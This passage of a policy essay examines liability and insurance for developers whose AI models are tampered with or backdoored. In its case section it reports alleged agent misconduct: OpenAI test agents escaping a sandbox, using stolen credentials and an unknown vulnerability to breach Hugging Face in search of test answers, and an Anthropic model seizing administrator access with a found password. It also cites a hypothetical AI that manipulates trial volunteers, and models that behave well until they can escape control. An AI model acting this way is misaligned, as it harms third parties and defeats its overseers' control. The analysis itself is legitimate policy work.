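If courts decide that a model is a product, tampering may be one of the easier defects to bring under strict liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentary on American law, explains that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has treated design defects much like negligence, with courts weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. The guide keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. A model with a planted backdoor departs from what its developer intended. The developer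 could answer that a typical manufacturing defect affects a few items from the production line, whereas every copy of a poisoned model has the same flaw. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

Hyperdimensional argues that software companies have enjoyed an implicit "liability wall" because tort law mostly deals with physical harm and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a programmer. It adds that no general statute protects software, so judges could remove the wall without new legislation. Its example is a 2021 ruling in which a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, whose app had a filter showing the user's speed, after a fatal high-speed crash. As in the Character.AI case, the claim was about deaths, so the ruling doesn't help a shop that has lost sales.

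### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and expressly treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. Hyperdimensional says that Europe's software liability rules don't apply to AI systems, but that appears to confuse this directive with a separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

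Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act contributes to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. A European patient injured by a tampered model would therefore avoid much of the American argument over whether the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. The developer also couldn't rely on its terms of service, because the directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit this liability by contract.

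Victims also get help proving their claims. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

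These rules suit claims about AI well, because the developer holds the training records that might reveal tampering. But the developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, unless the member state concerned has removed this defence. The defence might succeed if a model contained a backdoor that no known audit could find. It would then protect the developer in the cases where better research on detection would be most useful.

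The directive also covers only a narrow set of losses. Companies and government agencies cannot claim under it. Individuals can, but only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. If a tampered assistant erased a family's photographs, the family would have a claim. The preamble says that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

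If the hypothetical $100 million loss had occurred in Europe, the directive would not have made the developer liable for any of it. The bank and most of the shops could not claim because they are companies, nor could the depositors, who lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property. National law might help some of these victims, since several European countries are more willing than the United States to allow claims for purely financial loss.

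### Three software failures

Tampering with AI models has not yet cost their developers large sums, so the best evidence about who bears the costs comes from ordinary software and one brief incident at an AI company.

The closest precedent is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's official updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later said the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Like the buyers of a poisoned model, these customers received tampered software from a supplier they trusted.

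Nobody has established the total loss. The cyber-risk firms BitSight and Kovrr estimated insured losses at $90 million, which leaves out what government agencies and uninsured companies spent. At the high end, IronNet, a security vendor, reported a survey in which affected firms put their average loss at 11% of annual revenue. That figure is hard to believe, because the attackers ignored most of the networks they could have entered.

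SolarWinds spent tens of millions of dollars on investigation and repairs, and its share price fell by about 40% within a week. In 2022 it agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit for $26 million, which its insurers paid, but no customer appears to have won damages from the company in court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in 2023, alleging that it had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

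Customers and taxpayers bore the remaining costs. Companies and agencies searched and rebuilt their own networks. Federal courts began accepting their most sensitive filings on paper or on secure devices. In 2021 Congress gave the US cybersecurity agency an extra $650 million, partly in response to the attack.

The second failure was an ordinary mistake, not an attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. The case shows how contracts divide a large and immediate loss. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies and banks suffered more than half of that. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total.

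CrowdStrike recorded about $34 million in costs related to the outage in the three months to October 2024, and more in later quarters. It also gave customers free products, which it expected to reduce its revenue by about $30 million a quarter for a time. Even if these costs had reached $200 million, they would have been less than 4% of the Parametrix estimate, which leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

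Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million. Its revenue fell by $380 million, mostly because of refunds and compensation to passengers, and other expenses added $170 million, while it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's loss. Delta sued in Georgia, arguing that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent because testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. If Delta wins, suppliers will have reason to rely less on their liability caps, at least where they skipped an obvious precaution.

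The passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their claim in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act barred it. They could get ticket refunds from Delta, but those who had missed a wedding or a week's work mostly bore that loss themselves.

The third case is the only one involving a frontier AI developer. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions that xAI's chatbot Grok follows when it replies to people on X. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its internal policies, but did not name the person responsible. The model's weights were untouched, but the instructions are part of the system that runs the model, so this was a breach of integrity.

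No one has published an estimate of the loss. xAI had to restore the instructions, and it promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Users were exposed to the propaganda and had no remedy in contract or tort. The behaviour was so conspicuous that they noticed it within hours. A subtler bias could have influenced many more people, and xAI would have been no more liable for it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

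None of the three suppliers has yet had to pay large damages to its customers or to third parties, but on 16 November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI over a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face concluded they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

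One of California's two legal claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Xinhua reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

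The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights the public shares. California argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public. Nuisance claims can be expensive for companies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million. But that paint was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas California now has to persuade a court that the risk from a developer's experiments is also a nuisance.

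The suit seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. Courts have discretion in how they count violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, they would total $5 billion. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

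Any penalties would go to public funds. Restitution returns money that a company obtained improperly, so Hugging Face would normally have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of its investigation. Other third parties are in a similar position. Almazora reports that during a test with an outside partner, an early version of an Anthropic model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

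The suit is only weeks old, and its claims remain allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI also points to the detailed reports it has published since the intrusion. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the risks of ChatGPT to the public. Unlike California's complaint, Florida's includes claims for negligence and strict liability and asks for damages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

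California's case differs from one about tampering by an outsider. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack, and the state doesn't appear to allege that anyone had secretly altered them. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's reports and its answers to investigators. If an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, had poisoned a model, the developer would be a victim too, and could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the attacker was responsible for the harm.

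The claim about misleading statements would transfer most easily. A developer that advertises strong protection for its models while knowing it lacks that protection deceives customers even if no one has tampered with a model. A state could bring that claim without tracing any flawed code to an attacker. But a developer that promised nothing about integrity would face much less risk from such a claim.

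## The case for making developers liable

The argument for liability is that developers can prevent tampering with their models more cheaply than anyone else, but spend too little on prevention because other people bear most of the harm. If developers had to pay damages for that harm, the argument goes, they would spend more to prevent it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument about ordinary software in a 2004 essay. *Information Security and Externalities*, an updated version, describes how a software company decides what to spend on security. Better security means more programmers, fewer features and a later release. Poor security means some patches, occasional bad press and perhaps a few lost sales. The company ignores what its customers spend on security products, consultants and recovery from attacks. If customers could sue over defects, the company would have to consider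 some of those costs. Schneier accepts that it would then raise its prices. But customers already pay for insecurity, and he would rather they paid to fix the problem than to cope with it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American law imposes strict liability for such activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's examples include blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He is mainly worried about misuse and about models that pursue goals of their own. A compromised model raises a similar problem, because the best precautions anyone knows may not be enough.

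Weil doubts that strict liability would hold back useful products. If a model's benefits far exceed the harm it does, the developer and its customers can afford the damages. Liability would slow a release only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and Weil thinks a developer should hesitate in that case.

### Who can prevent tampering most cheaply

The first premise is strong for models that a developer keeps on its own servers, because only the developer can carry out most integrity measures. Lam (2016) reports in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* that Varian concluded liability should fall entirely on whoever can best manage the risk.

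Customers can still limit the damage. A bank can have its programmers review what a coding model writes, and can keep an AI agent away from systems it doesn't need. If the developer paid for every loss, the bank would have less reason to bother. Schneier would have the software company share responsibility with the attacker, whoever wrote the attack tool and the owner of the network. He objects that the network owner currently bears the whole loss.

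The case for liability is weak for models whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download such a model, plant a backdoor and pass on the doctored copy. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the genuine weights but can't make people check their copies against it. Holding the developer liable for doctored copies would mostly discourage it from publishing weights at all.

### Liability in the invented example

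In the Gordon–Loeb example, a compromise would cost the hypothetical developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. If the developer had to compensate everyone else in full, it would raise its integrity spending from $21.6 million to $90 million, the best amount for society.

That result assumes that victims always trace the harm to the developer. If they do so only one time in five, the developer expects to pay $1.8 billion in damages for each compromise. Adding its own $1 billion loss gives L = $2.8 billion, so vαL is 28, its square root is 5.29, and the developer spends $42.9 million. Liability doubles the developer's spending but closes less than a third of the underinvestment gap.

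Economists' standard remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them, which here multiplies them by five. The developer again expects to pay $9 billion for each compromise and spends $90 million. But when victims trace a compromise, the court has to award them $45 billion.

A developer that can pay only $20 billion isn't deterred by the other $25 billion it would owe. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof. It expects to pay $4 billion for each compromise (a fifth of $20 billion), so L is $5 billion and it spends $60.7 million.

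| Liability rule | Loss the developer counts | Integrity spending | Remaining chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 billion | $21.6 million | 3.2% |
| Full liability, always traced | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% |
| Full liability, traced one time in five | $2.8 billion | $42.9 million | 1.9% |
| Damages multiplied by five, developer can pay | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% |
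| Damages multiplied by five, developer can pay $20 billion | $5 billion | $60.7 million | 1.4% |

This developer could have paid the ordinary $9 billion, but the multiplier makes it judgment-proof by raising the damages above what it can pay. A company's ability to pay therefore limits how far the multiplier can make up for poor tracing.

American constitutional law may set a lower cap. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court suggested that when compensation is substantial, due process may allow punitive damages of no more than about the same amount. The award would then be $18 billion, and the developer would spend $57.8 million. Legislatures have more freedom to set multiples by statute, as Congress did when it tripled damages in antitrust cases.

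### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants punitive damages for a different reason. Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and the worst might leave no working courts. A developer that would go bankrupt paying for $20 billion of harm has no added financial reason to keep the harm from reaching $200 billion. Weil therefore proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller, related accident reveals it.

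His example is an AI system running a clinical trial. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The injured volunteers would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages because a system willing to deceive people might have done something far worse. A comparable tampering case would be thieves using a backdoor to rob one small company when the same backdoor was in the software of a thousand hospitals.

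Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on how often small accidents happen. Weil calculates that with 1,000 such "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss were $20 billion, the limit would be $20 trillion. With only ten warning shots, it would be $200 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how bad the disaster might have been, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for this.

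Tampering may produce few warning shots. A clumsy saboteur would cause small accidents, but a spy who plants a secret loyalty tries to keep the model from misbehaving until the loyalty is meant to take effect. Weil recognises the same problem with misaligned models that behave well until they have a chance to escape control. If warning shots prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release.

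### When a court cannot judge what care was reasonable

Under negligence, a court has to decide what the developer should have done. That is difficult for model integrity, which has no accepted security scale and few published audit methods.

Suppose the court looks at what other developers spend and mistakenly decides that $30 million would have been reasonable. The hypothetical developer would spend $30 million and owe nothing. The chance of compromise would be 2.5%, leaving other people with $225 million of expected harm. If the court instead mistakenly required $120 million, the developer would spend that too, because complying would still be cheaper than paying damages.

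Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems best, but the court still has to measure the harm. If the court counted only half of other people's losses, the developer would spend $64.2 million on precautions instead of $90 million.

Opponents of AI liability also point to the lack of settled standards. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks it premature to apply existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. This is a better argument against negligence liability than against strict liability, which doesn't depend on such norms.

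Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask too narrow a question. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, he expects them to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article defending negligence. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason they couldn't apply the same reasoning to a model. A search of lawsuits over models' dangerous behaviour found that the developer in each case claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. None argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

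Ramakrishnan also proposes an easier way to prove negligence. If a model plainly malfunctions, the victim could go to a jury without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. The jury could infer negligence from the malfunction, as it sometimes can when a product fails in a way products normally don't. This would help victims of tampering, who may struggle to find an expert with no ties to the large developers. The developer could still try to show that it was careful and that a foreign intelligence service had beaten good defences.

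Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals would give developers a duty to guard against models doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. This would help with purely financial losses, which negligence law mostly doesn't cover. The duty would probably apply to a model that deliberately writes flaws into a bank's software for thieves to use.

Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a developer that had to pay for every attack might withhold it from everyone. This objection is weaker for tampering, because a backdoor doesn't benefit the public and a developer can usually protect a model's integrity without removing useful abilities. But strict liability would still make releasing any model more expensive.

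A negligence rule can also work better when the developer is judgment-proof. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of harm | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability | Cost plus all expected harm |
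|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced regime if the court required it, because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages. On these figures, negligence wouldn't also encourage the comprehensive regime, at least for a developer that cared only about money, although Ramakrishnan thinks it would. The basic regime would cost such a developer $60 million even if it were certain to lose in court, so it wouldn't spend $200 million to avoid being found negligent.

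### Prevention, repair and prices

A company that spends more because of liability may still spend the money badly. Lam models a software company that can invest in preventing attacks or in finding bugs before attackers do. When the company finds a bug, it tells its users, and those with enough expertise protect themselves, for example by installing a patch, which takes time and money.

With full liability, the company pays for all the damage but not for its users' patching, so finding bugs looks cheaper to the company than it really is. Lam shows that the company therefore spends too much on finding bugs and too little on preventing attacks, releasing a less secure product and fixing it later.

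Lam proposes making the company pay for only part of users' losses and setting a minimum standard for prevention. Regulators can check prevention by testing a product against known attacks before release, but they can't easily tell how hard a company is looking for unknown bugs.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by vetting its training data lightly and relying on finding backdoors after release. If it found one, it would replace the model, but its customers would have to check months of code. The distortion should be smaller when most of the harm falls on strangers, because they can't do the developer's repair work for it. Lam's model also leaves out prices and assumes a monopoly.

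In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August and Tunca compare three policies: making the software company pay for losses from attacks on unknown flaws, making it share the cost of patching, and setting security standards. They find that making the company pay for losses mostly leaves society worse off, even when the company improves its security in response. This is because the company raises its price to reduce the number of users who might claim, so some people who would have benefited from the software go without it.

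In August and Tunca's model, each user who doesn't patch makes attacks more likely for everyone else. They would have the software company bear part of the cost of patching, perhaps through a discount for customers who agree to patch promptly, rather than hold users liable for not patching. They recommend this where attacks on unknown flaws are likely, and security standards where such attacks are rare.

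Hidden tampering resembles an unknown flaw. By this reasoning, a developer should help pay for customers to check and replace suspect code. This would also reduce the distortion that Lam describes. But customers of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so fewer would leave the model itself unrepaired.

Customers may also pay twice for protection. In an abstract posted by the torts professor Robinette, Mark Geistfeld points out that many accident victims already have insurance, such as health insurance. If strict liability makes a developer insure the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. They lose out unless the gain in safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs. The argument is weaker when tampering harms strangers, who don't buy the model and may have no insurance against the loss.

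### Liability and the incentive to investigate

Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection, which applies to both liability rules, is that liability may discourage developers from investigating their own models. An investigation creates evidence that a victim's lawyers can use. The evidence may show that the model caused the harm or that the developer knew about the danger, and such knowledge can lead to punitive damages.

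Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability solves only part of the problem, because victims still need evidence that the model caused their loss, and evidence that the developer knew of the danger tends to increase the award.

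Suppose the invented developer has released a model with a backdoor it hasn't found. The backdoor has already done $3 billion of damage to other people, and will do $9 billion if nobody stops it. If the developer searches for the backdoor, finds it and announces it, it has to pay the $3 billion. If it doesn't search, it has a one-in-five chance of paying $9 billion. That averages $1.8 billion, so not searching saves the developer $1.2 billion on average.

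The best reply is to make staying ignorant more expensive than searching for the harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to discover and disclose the harm. If the fivefold multiplier applied only to undisclosed harm, staying ignorant would cost the hypothetical developer $9 billion on average, or $4 billion if it could pay no more than $20 billion, both more than the $3 billion it would pay after an honest search.

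Legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that hadn't hired independent auditors, or hold their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these measures would fully remove the incentive not to look for backdoors, and concludes that independent experts or officials need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs. It is also hard to decide how to treat a developer that searches and finds nothing, because exempting it from the extra damages would reward cheap audits that were unlikely to find a backdoor.

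### Bills in California and Congress

California nearly adopted a form of liability in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied the negligence standard by requiring developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used.

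SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access and unsafe modification after training, including by sophisticated attackers. This requirement would have covered an intruder who altered the weights, but might not have covered someone who poisoned public web pages before training. The state attorney general could have sued for damages and penalties, but victims would have gained no new right to sue.

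California has since passed a narrower law, AB 316, which Ramakrishnan describes as barring defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. The law could matter if one of a developer's models tampered with its successor.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. It counts financial injury as harm, so it could help some people who have no claim under current tort law. The bill doesn't single out tampering, but a planted backdoor could qualify as a dangerous defect. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan's article appeared in 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

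Other proposals focus on third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer first released as an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would leave stronger state laws in place.

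Whether the SAFE AI Act would cover tampering depends on whose intentions count, because the attacker intends the compromised model to rob people and the developer doesn't. The draft would help victims most if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer. Even then, the bank in the earlier example is a customer and might have to rely on its contract, while its depositors and the local shops would have a better claim to be third parties.

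### Anthropic's position

In 2024 Anthropic favoured a limited form of liability. In a letter quoted by Weil, the company asked California to amend SB 1047 to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice might not be good enough, and that nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

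By late 2026 Anthropic was emphasising rules that apply before any harm occurs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. Liability is not one of the five, but that doesn't mean Anthropic opposes it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that a draft bill it circulated that autumn left out some measures Anthropic would like to see become law.

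## The case for requiring insurance

Developers pay damages only after harm has occurred. If the law also required them to insure against that liability, they would pay for the risk beforehand through premiums, and an insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to check their work.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the general argument in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version for the Cato Institute. They think insurance often makes people more careful, not less as economists usually expect, because insurers know more about risk than most of their customers and lose money when they misjudge it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer makes more money if fewer accidents happen. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, cut its prices and win customers from its rivals.

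### How insurers regulate

An insurer's basic tool is the risk-based premium, which falls when the customer becomes safer. For example, an insurer only has to estimate how much sprinklers reduce claims and offer a matching discount. Each building owner can then decide whether sprinklers are worth installing, whereas a government regulator has to decide whether to require them in every building. Similarly, an AI developer might get $2 million off its premium for having three people approve every change to its training data. It would accept if the approvals cost $1 million in staff time and delays, but not if they cost $5 million.

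Insurers make other precautions a condition of cover and may send someone to check them. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, pollution insurers send engineers to examine the construction of landfills. An inspector visiting an AI developer could test its precautions by trying to alter a dataset without permission.

Insurers can also refuse claims. Checking every application thoroughly is expensive, so insurers often accept the customer's answers and investigate closely only when the customer makes a claim. If the customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing. This threat encourages honesty, but when an insurer carries it out, victims lose compensation if the developer can't pay them itself. Compulsory motor insurance in many countries avoids this problem by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the policyholder.

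Finally, insurers pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers jointly run an institute that crash-tests new cars. They also offer discounts, often of 20%, for a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter protects other people's cars too. An insurer that covers many of those cars gains from this wider protection, which the individual owner ignores. Similarly, an insurer covering every leading AI developer would gain from a better backdoor audit whichever developer used it.

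To reduce the external cost, a mandate has to cover the developer's liability to others. An insurer that covers only a driver's own injuries has no reason to discourage huge cars, which protect the driver but endanger everyone else. Likewise, an insurer that covered only a developer's retraining costs would have no reason to reduce risks that fall only on others.

### Trout's two-step test

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by the policy researcher Cristian Trout, examines when these methods outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers and would profit from a larger market. Trout says in a shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), that the research came before the job and that AIUC did not pay for it.

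Trout first asks whether something already distorts how much care developers take. If nothing does, insurance can only make matters worse. The distortions Trout identifies include the race for market share, shared research, developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe, and the industry's common reputation. The accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power in general, and one AI company's disaster could do the same to its competitors. Each company would like the others to pay for preventing it. Trout also thinks that young companies with optimistic founders neglect rare disasters, and that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

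Trout finds that insurers try harder to overcome moral hazard when they have a few large customers than when they have many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and an insurer with most of the market keeps more of the benefit from its own safety research. But insurers struggle when the technology changes quickly, criminals adapt to defences, or losses appear long after their cause.

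Tampering with frontier models easily passes the first step. On the second, insurers would have only a handful of very large customers and would face all three of those difficulties. Delay is especially awkward. If a policy covers everything that happens during the year, whenever the claims arrive, the insurer may have to pay for a backdoor that nobody finds for a decade. If it covers only claims made during the year, the developer may have no cover by the time someone finds the backdoor. In both cases, the premium changes too late to penalize the developer for the original carelessness.

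Trout is more hopeful about measuring AI risk because testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear power station. This reasoning is stronger for ordinary failures than for hidden tampering, which black-box audits can easily miss.

### The invented example with insurance

In the Gordon–Loeb example, a compromise costs the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Assume that the developer is fully liable for the $9 billion and has a policy that covers all of it but not the developer's own loss. Assume also that the insurer has no expenses or profit.

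If the premium is flat, nothing the developer does will change it, so the developer counts only its own $1 billion and spends $21.6 million on integrity, the same as it would with no liability.

If the premium reflects half of each reduction in risk, a precaution that cuts expected claims by $10 million takes $5 million off the premium. The developer then counts its own $1 billion plus half of the $9 billion, so L is $5.5 billion. The square root of vαL is 7.42, and spending rises to $64.2 million. If the premium reflects the whole reduction, spending rises to $90 million, the best amount for society.

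| Premium | Loss the developer counts | Integrity spending | Remaining chance of compromise | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $1 billion | $21.6 million | 3.2% | $284.6 million |
| Reflects half of each risk reduction | $5.5 billion | $64.2 million | 1.3% | $121.4 million |
| Reflects all of each risk reduction | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% | $90 million |

Without insurance, a fully liable developer that could pay $9 billion would have spent $90 million on care, so even a perfect premium only undoes the moral hazard that the policy creates. Insurance does better when the developer is judgment-proof. If it could pay only $3 billion of the $9 billion, liability alone would make it spend $53.2 million. The half-accurate premium would raise that to $64.2 million, but the flat premium would cut it to $21.6 million. In this example, insurance increases care only if the premium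 reflects more than a third of each risk reduction, because the developer could pay a third of the damages itself.

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy such a policy, because it would be paying to cover damages it could otherwise escape. This is one of Trout's reasons for making insurance compulsory. Trout also argues that competing developers fail to coordinate on safety, and that overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance. Some small AI companies do insure voluntarily. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain that these companies need insurance to win corporate customers, and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC.) A large company can instead reassure customers with its own promise, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it offered to cover copyright claims over its AI tools.

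### Premiums tied to sales

Two critics of insurance as regulation, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers will be able to tell a safer AI developer from a riskier one. Trout accepts that insurers would then lack an important tool, but argues that a crude premium can still discourage risky expansion. The premium can rise with sales, for example, or with the number of sensitive industries that use the model.

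Suppose an insurer charges every developer 5% of sales. One developer could sell its model to hospitals for $200 million a year and make $8 million in profit before insurance. The premium on those sales would be $10 million, so the developer stays out of the market. The premium has done some good if the sales would have caused an average of $15 million of harm a year, but if they would have caused only $3 million, it has kept a useful product from hospitals.

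A premium based on sales doesn't encourage developers to improve their audits or access controls. It also misses models that a developer uses only internally, which earn nothing but could still tamper with their successors. An insurer could charge for computing power as well as sales, but careful and careless developers would still pay the same rates.

### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Trout compares two possible laws and thinks the broad one would achieve very little.

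| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Mostly everyday accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the specified catastrophes |
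| Captives | Allowed | Barred |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete on price and wait to learn from claims how large the risk is. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive has little independence from its parent and no reason to coordinate research with the parent's competitors.

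Under the narrow mandate, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer so much cover. Trout wants the developers to form a mutual instead, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would return any surplus to the developers and could borrow their engineers as inspectors. If the developers failed to agree on one, the government would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this to cost developers more, so the threat of it should encourage them to form the mutual.

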